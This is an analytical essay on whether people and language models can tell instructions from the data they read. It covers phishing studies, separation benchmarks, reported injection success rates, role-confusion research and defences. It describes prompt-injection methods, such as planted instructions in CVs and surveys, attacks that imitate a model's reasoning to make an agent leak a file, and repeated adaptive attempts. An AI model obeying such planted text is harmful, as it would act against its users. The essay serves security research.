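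In both scanning studies, however, the researchers told people beforehand whether they would have to act or only remember. The studies therefore cover what happens after a person has adopted an instruction, but they don't test how a reader works out that the choir's request is not theirs to adopt.

### Remembering who said what

People tell instructions from data partly through source monitoring, which means judging where a memory came from. In a 1993 review, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much it includes about a voice, a place, a feeling or the effort of thinking something up, rather than from a stored label. An assistant who remembers the employer's tone and the look of the office concludes that the employer made the request. This judgement is usually quick and effortless, though people can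 reason it through when a lot depends on it.

People infer where a memory came from, and they can be wrong. In a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of names of people who weren't famous. A day later, they were more likely to judge those names famous than similar names they had never seen, because the names felt familiar and they had forgotten why. The assistant is therefore least likely to mistake the source of a request while the letter is still on the desk. A month later, the assistant may remember that somebody wanted replies in French but be wrong about who.

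People who know the source of a text can still be influenced by it. Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically believe a statement as they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues gave people definitions of supposed Hopi words and told them after each one whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded at that moment and they had to press a button. Later, people correctly remembered false definitions as false 55 percent of the time if they had not been interrupted, but only 35 percent if they had. Interruptions made little difference to their memory of true definitions.

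In a 1993 experiment, Gilbert's group marked text in a way that resembles the role tags in a language model's input. People read crime reports in which black text was true and red text was false, then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for a particular digit on the screen. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years when the red text made the crime sound worse and about 6 when it made the crime sound milder. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 and 6 years respectively. So when people were distracted, the red text affected their decisions even though they knew the colour code.

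Later experiments narrowed Gilbert's conclusion. Uri Hasson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that readers learn almost nothing from being told a made-up definition is false, which may be why they forget that it is false. When the researchers used statements that would be informative if false, such as that a person owns a television, interruptions no longer made people misremember false statements as true. Tobias Richter and colleagues (2009) found that distracted readers could still reject false statements on subjects they knew well. The effect therefore seems strongest when readers have nothing to check a statement against.

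All of these experiments tested whether people believe statements, not whether they obey commands. But they suggest how embedded text could affect someone who would never obey it. A recruiter who reads "approve this candidate for interview" in a CV won't take it as an order but, if tired, may still be influenced by the praise around it.

People also check what others tell them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Dan Sperber and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. Some assess the speaker's competence and goodwill, and others compare the message with what the listener already believes. The paper compares this to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear a collision at every step but quickly notice anyone heading towards them. This is close to Schneier and Raghavan's interruption reflex and has the same weakness, which is that nothing prompts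 the reader to look harder at a message that seems routine.

### How often deception works

Phishing emails are written to look routine. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the responses of 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Between January and October 2023, the organisation sent each employee up to eight simulated phishing emails, at most one a month. Anyone who clicked the link failed. The organisation had randomly divided the staff into five groups, four of which received different kinds of training whenever they failed, while a control group saw only an error page.

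The failure rate depended mostly on the email. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of its recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. The researchers' Black Hat talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, summarized the finding as "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A single percentage for human susceptibility to phishing therefore means very little without knowing which emails produced it.

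In the first month 9.7 percent of employees failed, and by the end 56 percent had failed at least once. The other 44 percent might look like the reliable people that the argument for brain emulation needs, but many of them were probably just lucky. If everyone were equally likely to click on a given email, and $p_i$ is the overall failure rate for email $i$, the share of people who fail at least once is

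$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each phishing email, the published failure rates imply that about 65 percent would have failed at least once and about 35 percent would have had a clean record by chance. 44 percent actually had one, which shows that some people were more careful than others but is not evidence of a large group who never fall for phishing. Some of those with a clean record may not have opened every email.

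Training helped very little. Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. One explanation is that people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions triggered by a failure ended within ten seconds. People who completed the interactive version were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

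Other large studies conflict on whether training helps. In a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation, Lain and colleagues found that people who received training after clicking failed more often afterwards than those who received none. Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of data from a company with 19,000 employees and concluded that training helped against persuasive emails. But their study had no randomised control group and relied on a statistical model, so the two randomised trials are better evidence.

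There is less evidence on security professionals, and more of it concerns how they detect phishing than how often they fail. Rick Wash interviewed 21 IT experts in 2020 about phishing emails they had caught. They typically began by trying to make sense of the email as an ordinary message. Small discrepancies accumulated until something, often a link they were supposed to click, made them suspect fraud, and they investigated only after that. This fits the idea of an interruption reflex. But the study covered only successes, and experts do fail. In March 2025 Troy Hunt, who runs the data-breach site Have I Been Pwned, entered his login details on a fake Mailchimp page while tired and jet-lagged. The attackers copied a mailing list of about 16,000 people.

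### Is phishing the same kind of mistake?

These numbers are not good evidence that people can't separate instructions from data. A phishing email arrives by a legitimate channel, and the employee's real IT department also sends emails asking people to click on links. The employee is therefore right to treat the message as an instruction and wrong only about who sent it. In the choir example, nobody has forged anything. An assistant who wrote the summary in French would be mistaking data for an instruction, which is a different and much stranger error.

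The objection is sound, so phishing rates measure how well people judge authority and show almost nothing about how well they notice instructions meant for others. The objection also limits what the existence proof can establish. It is reasonable to claim that some people almost never act on an instruction that is plainly part of the material they are working on, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone almost never falls for a skilled impersonation.

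In some jobs, recognising who an instruction is for gives no protection. In November 2026 Schneier on Security discussed a fraud at luxury hotels. Attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox, copied the style of genuine refund requests and had fraudulent ones approved. Reservations staff are supposed to act on emails from strangers, and the hotels' guest-first culture discouraged them from hesitating. The fraudulent requests went to the right people and were of a kind they handle every day, so staff could have caught them only by checking where they came from.

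Prompt injections can likewise test either skill. A person can easily dismiss an instruction in a CV to approve the candidate, because readers aren't supposed to take orders from a CV. An instruction attributed to the head of recruitment is harder to dismiss, especially if the head of recruitment sometimes adds notes to CVs. A fair comparison between people and language models would have to score these cases separately.

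### The test nobody has given to people

Zverev and colleagues' probe test measures how well language models tell instructions from data, using 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. No published study appears to have given the test to people. Researchers could give office workers the same tasks, put an unrelated instruction either in the manager's request or in the document, and count how often the workers carry it out.

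The study would be harder to run well. Participants would soon notice the odd lines and treat them as a game, so most of the documents would have to contain none. If people are as good as they seem, the study would also need to be large. When a group makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$. Showing that people fail less than once in 1,000 trials would therefore take about 3,000 trials without an error.

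Several experiments come close to testing this directly. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and models identical prompts. Each prompt contained two sentences, and the usual task was to say whether the second followed from the first. When the researchers inserted an irrelevant remark between the sentences, such as a complaint that inflections are annoying, both people and models ignored it and did the usual task. When the inserted line asked for something else, such as whether the two sentences meant the same thing, people answered that question, while most of the models tended to stick with the usual task. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though inconsistently.

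People in that experiment were right to follow the inserted questions, because everything on the page came from the researchers. The result shows that people readily obey whatever looks like the instruction when they have no sign that it comes from somebody else. They may rely more on context to tell instructions from data than the translator and proofreader examples suggest.

Two other studies compared people with AI agents on websites that use dark patterns, deceptive designs such as a pre-selected extra in a shopping basket. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that these designs steered people in 31 percent of tasks on purpose-built sites and agents in 60 to 79 percent. The gap varied by type of design. Messages about how popular an item was worked on people 18 percent of the time and on every agent at least 60 percent of the time. Items or charges added without asking caught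 people 55 percent of the time, slightly more often than they caught the best agent.

In *SusBench* (2025), by contrast, 29 people and five agents avoided dark patterns about equally well. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but probably not one as large as *DECEPTICON* found. The choice of websites and tricks evidently matters a great deal, as it does with phishing. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Cuvin and colleagues tested. Most dark patterns don't contain an instruction, so neither study settles how well people would do on the separation test.

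Online surveys could have accidentally supplied the missing data on how people respond to instructions meant for a machine. Some researchers add such instructions to their questionnaires to catch respondents who let a chatbot answer for them. *Safeguarding Crowdsourcing Surveys from ChatGPT through Prompt Injection* reports that this detects model-written answers with more than 98 percent effectiveness. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) advises hiding the instructions from human respondents, because visible ones could influence their behaviour. This is sensible survey design, but surveys that follow the advice don't record how people respond when they see the instructions.

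Surveys do provide evidence of the opposite error, missing an instruction meant for you. To check that respondents are paying attention, researchers sometimes bury a line in the text telling them to skip the question below and click somewhere else. Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced this kind of check in a 2009 experiment, and nearly half of their participants failed it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes such lapses as ordinary, even among people who are trying hard. The models' test also counts this error, since a model has to carry out the extra instruction when it appears in the right place. Some people might therefore score worse than expected because they skim.

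Without a human score, nobody can say whether a model has reached "human-level" instruction-data separation, or how far short it falls. That score would also depend on who took the test. A bored survey respondent might set a standard that a model could meet fairly easily, while an experienced secretary with time to read a letter might set one close to perfection. The argument for modelling the brain requires only that some people, such as the secretary, can separate instructions from data well.

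## How well do language models tell instructions from data, and why do they fail?

Researchers have run the separation test on language models, though nobody has run it on people. In 2024, they tested nine models without special guidance, and even the best model acted on more than a quarter of the stray instructions in its data. By late 2026, developers were reporting failure rates of a few percent or less in many settings, even against deliberate attacks, but persistent attackers can still push some of these rates much higher.

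### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues describe a language model as a function $g$ that takes an instruction $s$ and some data $d$ and returns a probability for every possible reply. They then add a probe $x$, an unrelated instruction, to one input or the other. The separation score is the average difference this makes:

$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; D\big(g(s,\; x+d),\; g(s+x,\; d)\big).$$

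The symbol $+$ joins two texts, $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that ran its two inputs together would receive the same text either way and score 0, while a model that followed the probe only when it was among the instructions would reply very differently in the two cases and score high.

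Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are too many possible replies and the probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. The practical version checks the reply for a single telltale word. In one test item, the model has to classify a sentence about a product launch as positive, negative or neutral, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", would hardly ever appear in a classification of the sentence, so its presence shows that the model answered the probe.

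The researchers run each item twice. If $N_I$ is the number of items in which the word appears when the probe is an instruction, and $N_{\text{both}}$ is the number of those in which it also appears when the probe is in the data, then

$$\widehat{\text{sep}}(g) = \frac{N_I - N_{\text{both}}}{N_I}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on 100 items. It answers the probe in 80 of them when the probe is an instruction, and in 60 of those 80 it also answers when the probe is in the data. Its separation score is (80 − 60)/80, or 25 percent. The researchers also report the 80 percent, as a "utility" score, because a model that rarely follows the probe anywhere can still have a high separation score.

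A model that judges the sentence correctly still fails the item if it also gives the name for a group of crows. This mistake is milder than the French summary of the choir's letter, where the stray request spoils the task itself.

### The results from 2024

In the basic version of the test, the instructions went into the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions, and the data went into the user's message. Separation scores ranged from 13.3 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73.2 percent for Google's Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8 percent, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6 percent. Gemma-2B's score is less impressive because the model followed the probe only 36.7 percent of the time even when the probe was among the instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that smaller models often separate better only because they struggle to do two things at once.

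This version of the test was difficult for the models because developers train them to do what user messages ask. When a longer prompt labelled the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, GPT-4's separation rose to 95.3 percent and its utility to 96.6 percent. It still answered a probe in the data in roughly 400 of the 9,160 items. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write much of the test.

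Extra training raised the average separation of the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 percent. But their average utility fell from 67.8 to 50 percent, which means they became worse at following the probe where they should. Zverev and colleagues concluded that larger models and more training data were unlikely to solve the problem, and that solving it might require a different design. All nine models are now obsolete, but GPT-4's two scores still show how much one model's separation can depend on how the surrounding software presents the text.

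### How things stood in late 2026

Developers now mostly publish success rates for prompt injection instead of separation scores. A separation test plants harmless instructions, while an injection test uses text designed to trick the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. They call an injection indirect if the text arrives in outside material such as a document, webpage or email, which is also how the choir's request reaches the model.

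Most published results concern agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder took figures for Anthropic's models from its system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. Cross (2026) reported OpenAI's results from October in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
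|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
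| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | not given | 2.87% | Cross |

Anthropic's models have improved on the same tests. The success rate of adaptive attacks in coding tests fell by four-fifths from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and the rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Resistance also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding tests but gave way in most cases when it was operating a graphical interface. The companies can't be ranked by these percentages, because the tests differ in their tasks, attacks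 and number of attempts.

GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks but 97.13 percent of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The indirect rate is more relevant to an assistant that reads other people's letters.

The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model withstands most existing tests but isn't immune. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, just as the developers have one in reporting strengths.

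### Why human testers get through more often

A low attack success rate on a fixed test can be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

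By the $3/n$ rule, 720 runs without a failure would at best put the failure rate below about 0.4 percent, and only for attacks like those on the list. A fixed test estimates the average failure rate over attacks that somebody wrote in advance, and the developer may have trained the model on similar ones. Human testers search for the worst case, because they can watch what the model does and change approach until something works. Similarly, how often employees fall for phishing depends mostly on who writes the emails.

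Persistence matters even without any cleverness. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000 and attempts are independent, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of succeeding within 200 attempts and a 63 percent chance within 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 200, but the measured figure was 78.6 percent. So some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, and in some, all 200 attempts failed.

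Rehberger's result also shows that agent security is different from instruction-data separation. Rehberger said the attack did not tell the model what to do, so it could work even on an agent that separates instructions from data perfectly.

Developers use human testers. Staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI safety report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The coding figures for Fable 5 also come from attacks that adapted to the model, so the recent improvement is not confined to fixed lists of attacks.

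*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites studies from 2025 in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, and offers an explanation for the gap. A model can resist an injected command by recognising that the text came from a webpage and therefore has no authority, or by recognising the command as a familiar type of attack. Only recognising the source would also protect the model against new attacks. The studies' results are what one would expect if the models had mostly learned to recognise types of attack.

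### Do models go by the tags or by the style?

To see whether models recognise sources at all, Ye and colleagues measured which role a model internally assigns to each piece of text. They worked as follows:

1. They took ordinary web text and made five copies, each inside the role tags for a different source: the developer, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply to the user, or a tool.
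2. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the numbers that its layers computed for each token.
3. They trained a simple classifier to work out from these numbers which tags surrounded the text. Because the wording was the same in all five copies, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.
4. They applied the classifier to real conversations.

The classifier's output for the user role is $P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ stands for the numbers at token $t$. The researchers call this output the token's "Userness" and define similar scores for the other roles.

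The classifier worked well on a correctly tagged conversation about gardening. For the reasoning role, it gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85 percent, the user's words 3 percent and the model's replies 5 percent. The reasoning still scored 83 percent when the researchers deleted all the tags, and 85 percent when they put the entire conversation inside user tags. The model's internal numbers evidently reflected the text's style much more than its tags.

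The researchers repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open models. Text written by users kept a Userness of 76 to 88 percent even inside tags that marked it as tool output, and its score for the tool role never rose above 20 percent. An agent faces this situation when a webpage contains text that reads like a user's request.

The measure also predicted when attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group with the highest. In 626 attempts that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the group that confused the model least to 90 percent in the group that confused it most. Rewriting the imitations in a neutral style without changing the argument cut their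 success rate from 61 to 10 percent, which is better evidence of causation than the correlations are.

A similar effect might explain why system prompts lose influence as they get longer. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less the model represented it as the developer's text, and adding more system tags did not change this.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist attacks by memorising them rather than by perceiving roles. The experiments support the claim about style better than the claim about memorisation. A model might also reject a command because it doesn't fit the user's task, which requires neither memorising attacks nor reading tags. A drive-through worker does much the same when a customer asks for the cash drawer. The classifier tests covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so they don't show how the newest commercial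 models represent roles.

People also rely on style, since they infer where a memory came from by its qualities. But a human assistant holding the choir's letter can see that it is a letter, and will not forget this because one sentence sounds like the employer. The tags gave the models equally clear information, but it hardly affected how they represented the text.

### Confusion without an attacker

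Panthi and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of pasted text, where nobody was trying to exploit it. When only a line break separated the pasted text from the user's remark in their 300 editing tasks, the share of remarks that ended up in the edited text ranged from 7.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 66.7 percent for OLMo-2-32B. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the smallest models in the study, but they found no consistent relation between model size and this rate.

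They then changed the boundary or the remark while keeping the rest of the task the same. The table gives the results for the three most advanced models they tested. Newer versions have since replaced all three.

| Model | Line break only | Blank line | Markers around the pasted text | Line break, remark that fits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 56.0% |
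| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 64.3% |

A blank line, which many human readers would take to mean that the pasted text had ended, did not significantly help any of the 20 models, but explicit markers helped 19 of them. The remark's style also mattered a lot, as Ye and colleagues' results would suggest. Opus 4.8 never worked a casual remark into code, but it worked in a remark that looked like a programmer's comment 81 percent of the time.

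That last figure probably overstates the models' weakness. If someone pastes code and types what looks like a code comment directly below it, a human editor might well assume the comment is part of the code. Panthi and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows how many would. The results with markers are a fairer measure of failure, because the model then has the information it needs. Even with markers, GPT-5.6 Sol got more than one task in ten wrong.

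Telling the models to leave out everything outside the markers brought the measured rate to zero in ten of them, including all three in the table. But in a check of 50 pieces of Python code that Opus 4.8 had edited under this instruction, 16 were no longer valid, eight of them because the model had copied the markers into its answer. With markers alone, all 50 were valid.

Software can supply some of the missing boundaries. Since September 2026, Claude Code's chat box in the VS Code editor has marked any paste with more than 800 characters or more than two line breaks. This rule would leave a third of the study's examples unmarked. It also wouldn't help when a user writes a whole message elsewhere, including the quotation, and pastes it all at once.

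### Is perfect prevention impossible?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make prompt injection impossible in models of the usual design. Their argument covers models that meet three conditions:

- The same layers process trusted instructions and untrusted text.
- Nothing in the design attaches a label to each token that users can't forge and later layers can't erase.
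- The model's decisions about refusing, using tools, choosing which policy applies and saving to memory come out of those same layers.

The proof does not apply if a separate program makes these decisions, or if the design keeps untrusted text out of the part of the model that makes them.

"Perfect prevention" has a technical meaning here. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions, $u$ and $u'$ two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and $C(s, u)$ the probabilities of the model's decisions about refusals, tools, policies and memory. Perfect prevention requires that

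$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s,u) = C(s,u') \quad \text{for all } s, u, u'.$$

A model's decisions may depend on the meaning of an untrusted text but must not depend on its wording or encoding. Pant and colleagues combine three results to show that a model of this kind can't guarantee this.

**The source of a token is uncertain.** Suppose a judge has to guess whether some internal numbers came from trusted or untrusted text, and both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

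$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV}),$$

where the total variation distance $\text{TV}$ is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best judge would be wrong 1 percent of the time. Single embeddings must overlap, because a word has the same one in an instruction and in a letter. For the deeper layers, where the model has already combined each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume it.

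**Untrusted text can influence a model's decisions.** In each layer, a token's new numbers are a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens, both trusted and untrusted. A model must give the untrusted text in a letter some weight to summarise it, so the letter could always influence a decision too.

The same meaning can be worded in practically endless ways, and training can include only a finite number of them. A model that behaves correctly on those wordings may still fail on others.

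All three points are reasonable, but together they establish little more than that zero risk can't be guaranteed. The third would apply to almost anything that learns from examples. The proof also concludes that the equality fails for some untrained wording, but its premises show only that training doesn't guarantee the equality. A child who has practised a hundred sums may get the next one right, even though the practice doesn't guarantee it. In their discussion, Pant and colleagues conclude more modestly that perfect prevention can't be guaranteed and that imperfect defences are still worth having.

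The definition also doesn't match what people usually mean by preventing prompt injection. It requires exactly equal probabilities, so a model would fail if rewording a harmless letter raised its chance of using a tool from one in a billion to two in a billion. But a model that sent an email whenever a letter contained a request for one, regardless of the wording, would satisfy the definition even though it never separated instructions from data.

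Most importantly, the proof doesn't show how large the risk is. Its formula for an attacker with a limited budget depends on a distance that nobody has measured, so the failure rate could be one in ten or one in ten billion. For example, in Pant and colleagues' own small experiment, two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, refused all five of the familiar types of attack tried on them. The attacks did change the length and tone of some replies, which shows that untrusted text influenced the output but not that it took control.

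The proof also doesn't explain why people seem to do better. It is about language models, but a human reader also uses one brain for instructions and letters, has no unforgeable label on each word, and has seen only a finite number of letters. If these conditions made it impossible in practice to separate instructions from data reliably, an experienced secretary couldn't do it either, and neither could an accurate emulation of one.

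### Is the weakness built in or a matter of training?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the weakness built in. David C's post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The post argues that a language model has no equivalent separation because it predicts the next token from all the text in its prompt. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, so developers should design systems to limit the damage from a successful attack.

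OpenAI has moved towards a similar position. According to The Decoder, it conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be completely solved. The security vendor Penligent summarises OpenAI's March 2026 guidance as advice to limit the effects of manipulation instead of trying to catch every malicious input. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes Ye and colleagues' prediction that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception.

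The opposing view is that failure rates depend on training and presentation, and can fall low enough not to matter. A headline in The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection for browsers. The best evidence for this view is that a model's design doesn't determine its failure rate. A better prompt alone raised GPT-4's separation score from 20.8 to 95.3 percent. Markers cut Opus 4.8's errors with pasted text by almost nine-tenths, so the model could use a clear boundary when it had one.

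Ye and colleagues reply that training a model to be suspicious makes it less useful, because a model that can't tell where a request came from has to distrust every request of that type, including real ones from its user. The loss of utility in Zverev and colleagues' trained models fits this, as do the broken Python files. GPT-4 is a counterexample, since its utility and separation rose together.

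For security, the view that the weakness is built in currently has the stronger case. An attacker can try thousands of variations and needs only one to work, so even a very low failure rate offers limited protection if the agent can move money or delete files. The choir secretary writes one letter and doesn't keep revising it to make a model obey. For ordinary correspondence like this, the relevant measure is the average failure rate, and the inseparability proof does not rule out that rate falling as low as a careful person's.

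But low attack success rates don't show that this has already happened. Learning to spot attacks may not help a model with the choir's letter, because a polite request for replies in French doesn't look like an attack. Su and colleagues found that harmless remarks caused errors in every commercial model they tested, and developers rarely publish results for such text.

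## Is a brain model needed to close the gap?

Developers don't necessarily need a brain model to fix the errors that harmless remarks still cause in commercial language models, even though a careful human reader would probably ignore most of those remarks and an accurate model of that reader's brain presumably would too.

### Possible and necessary

The existence proof supports the claim that an accurate model of a capable reader's brain would separate instructions from data as well as that reader does. It does not show that a system needs such a model to do this. For example, an accurate model of an accountant's brain could do long division, but a pocket calculator can also do it using a very different mechanism.

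Emulation would be necessary only if separating instructions from data depended on some detail of the brain that no other design could supply, such as the chemistry of certain synapses, and if researchers could not isolate that detail. If they could, engineers could build it into an ordinary network, producing brain-inspired AI without an emulation.

Researchers could look for evidence of such a detail by taking a brain model that can read, removing its biology bit by bit, and checking whether the skill disappears at some point however they train the model. No brain model can read yet, so this experiment isn't possible. Another sign would be if every other design got stuck at the same error rate however developers trained it. The results so far look different. For example, explicit markers around pasted text removed most of Claude Opus 4.8's errors without any change to the model.

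Nobody appears to have published evidence that the skill depends on an irreplaceable feature of brains. Patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex can understand an instruction and fail to carry it out, but this only shows which part of the brain people use for the skill.

A brain model could still be necessary, despite the lack of evidence that it is. No developer has shown that a language model matches an experienced secretary, and nobody could confirm a match without human scores on the same test. A brain model might also turn out to be the easiest route, even if it isn't the only one, depending on how well the alternatives work and what they cost.

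### Does the inseparability proof apply to brains?

The closest thing to an argument that a brain model is necessary is Pant and colleagues' proof that language models of the usual design can't guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection. If the proof applied to language models but not to brains, copying a brain might seem to solve the problem.

It describes a machine with a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a single table that turns each token into numbers. Brains have neither, so taken literally, it doesn't cover them. But its three conditions are general enough that we can ask whether something similar holds for a human reader.

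**Do brains process trusted and untrusted text together?** A spoken request is heard and a letter is read, so they start out in different parts of the brain, but they converge on language areas that respond to both speech and writing. Separate senses can't be the main reason people do well. If an employer emails "Please summarise this" with the choir's letter pasted underneath, both arrive through the eyes, and a competent assistant still writes the summary in English. In the brain scans by Sobrado and colleagues, rules to carry out and rules to memorise also shared a neural code. This condition therefore probably holds for written requests.

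Memory doesn't seem to give the brain a source label that text can't forge, because people infer where a memory came from and sometimes get it wrong. Perception is more reliable. Nothing the choir secretary writes can make the assistant hear the employer say it, and the assistant can look at the letter again while it is on the desk. So the assistant has information about the source that the secretary can't alter. The brain may attach this information to each phrase and keep it there while the person works out what to do, but this is conjecture.

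Evidence from patients with prefrontal damage suggests that acting on an instruction takes more than understanding it. But the brain regions that control action must receive what the language areas have understood, or nobody could follow a written request. The proof doesn't apply to a system whose decisions come from an outside program that the text can't control. Nobody knows whether the brain separates decisions from understanding strictly enough to qualify for that exception.

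The case for emulation doesn't depend on whether brains meet all three conditions. If they do, an emulation would have no guarantee either, and careful readers would be evidence that a system can do very well without a guarantee. If the proof doesn't apply to brains because they have something like separate channels, engineers can build separate channels directly. Pant and colleagues list three kinds of design that their proof doesn't cover, none of which requires a brain model: separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, attention that can't pass information from one to the other, and outside programs that authorise actions.

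They also cite ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, as an early example of the separation they have in mind. That seems generous, because their own standard requires a source label to survive every layer unchanged. ASIDE applies its rotation once, at the input, and nothing prevents later layers from undoing it. A design that falls outside an impossibility proof can still fail in practice, so tests have to show that these alternatives work.

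### Marking data inside the network

To convert an existing model to ASIDE, engineers add the rotation to its code, then train it on ordinary tasks with the instructions and inputs labelled. In the original experiments, Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 training examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained conventional models on the same examples with markers around the inputs.

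ASIDE raised the separation score for every model, with gains ranging from 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points for Mistral 7B. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent for injections hidden in text and from 15.3 to 8.8 percent for those hidden in code. On another test, the success rate was still 28.1 percent, down from 45.6 percent. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave stray instructions unrotated embeddings in a model that already had ASIDE. The model then followed them almost twice as often.

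In these tests, which involved a single request and reply, the models remained about as useful as before. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results when it applied ASIDE to a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE. The model still answered single questions well, but when the prompt included five worked examples, its score on a hard multiple-choice test fell from 68.3 to 52.1 percent. It also completed only 10 percent of the tasks on a benchmark that requires models to use tools. The researchers suspect the training data, which contained only single requests. If so, the rotation itself may not be the cause, and broader training might recover much of the loss.

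Their own design leaves the model's existing weights alone and adds gates to its attention, the step in which each token takes in information from earlier ones. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head calculates how much weight to give every earlier token. Let $e_j$ be a head's weight for token $j$ before the software scales the weights to add up to 1. The gated weight is

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{\sigma_j\, e_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k\, e_k},$$

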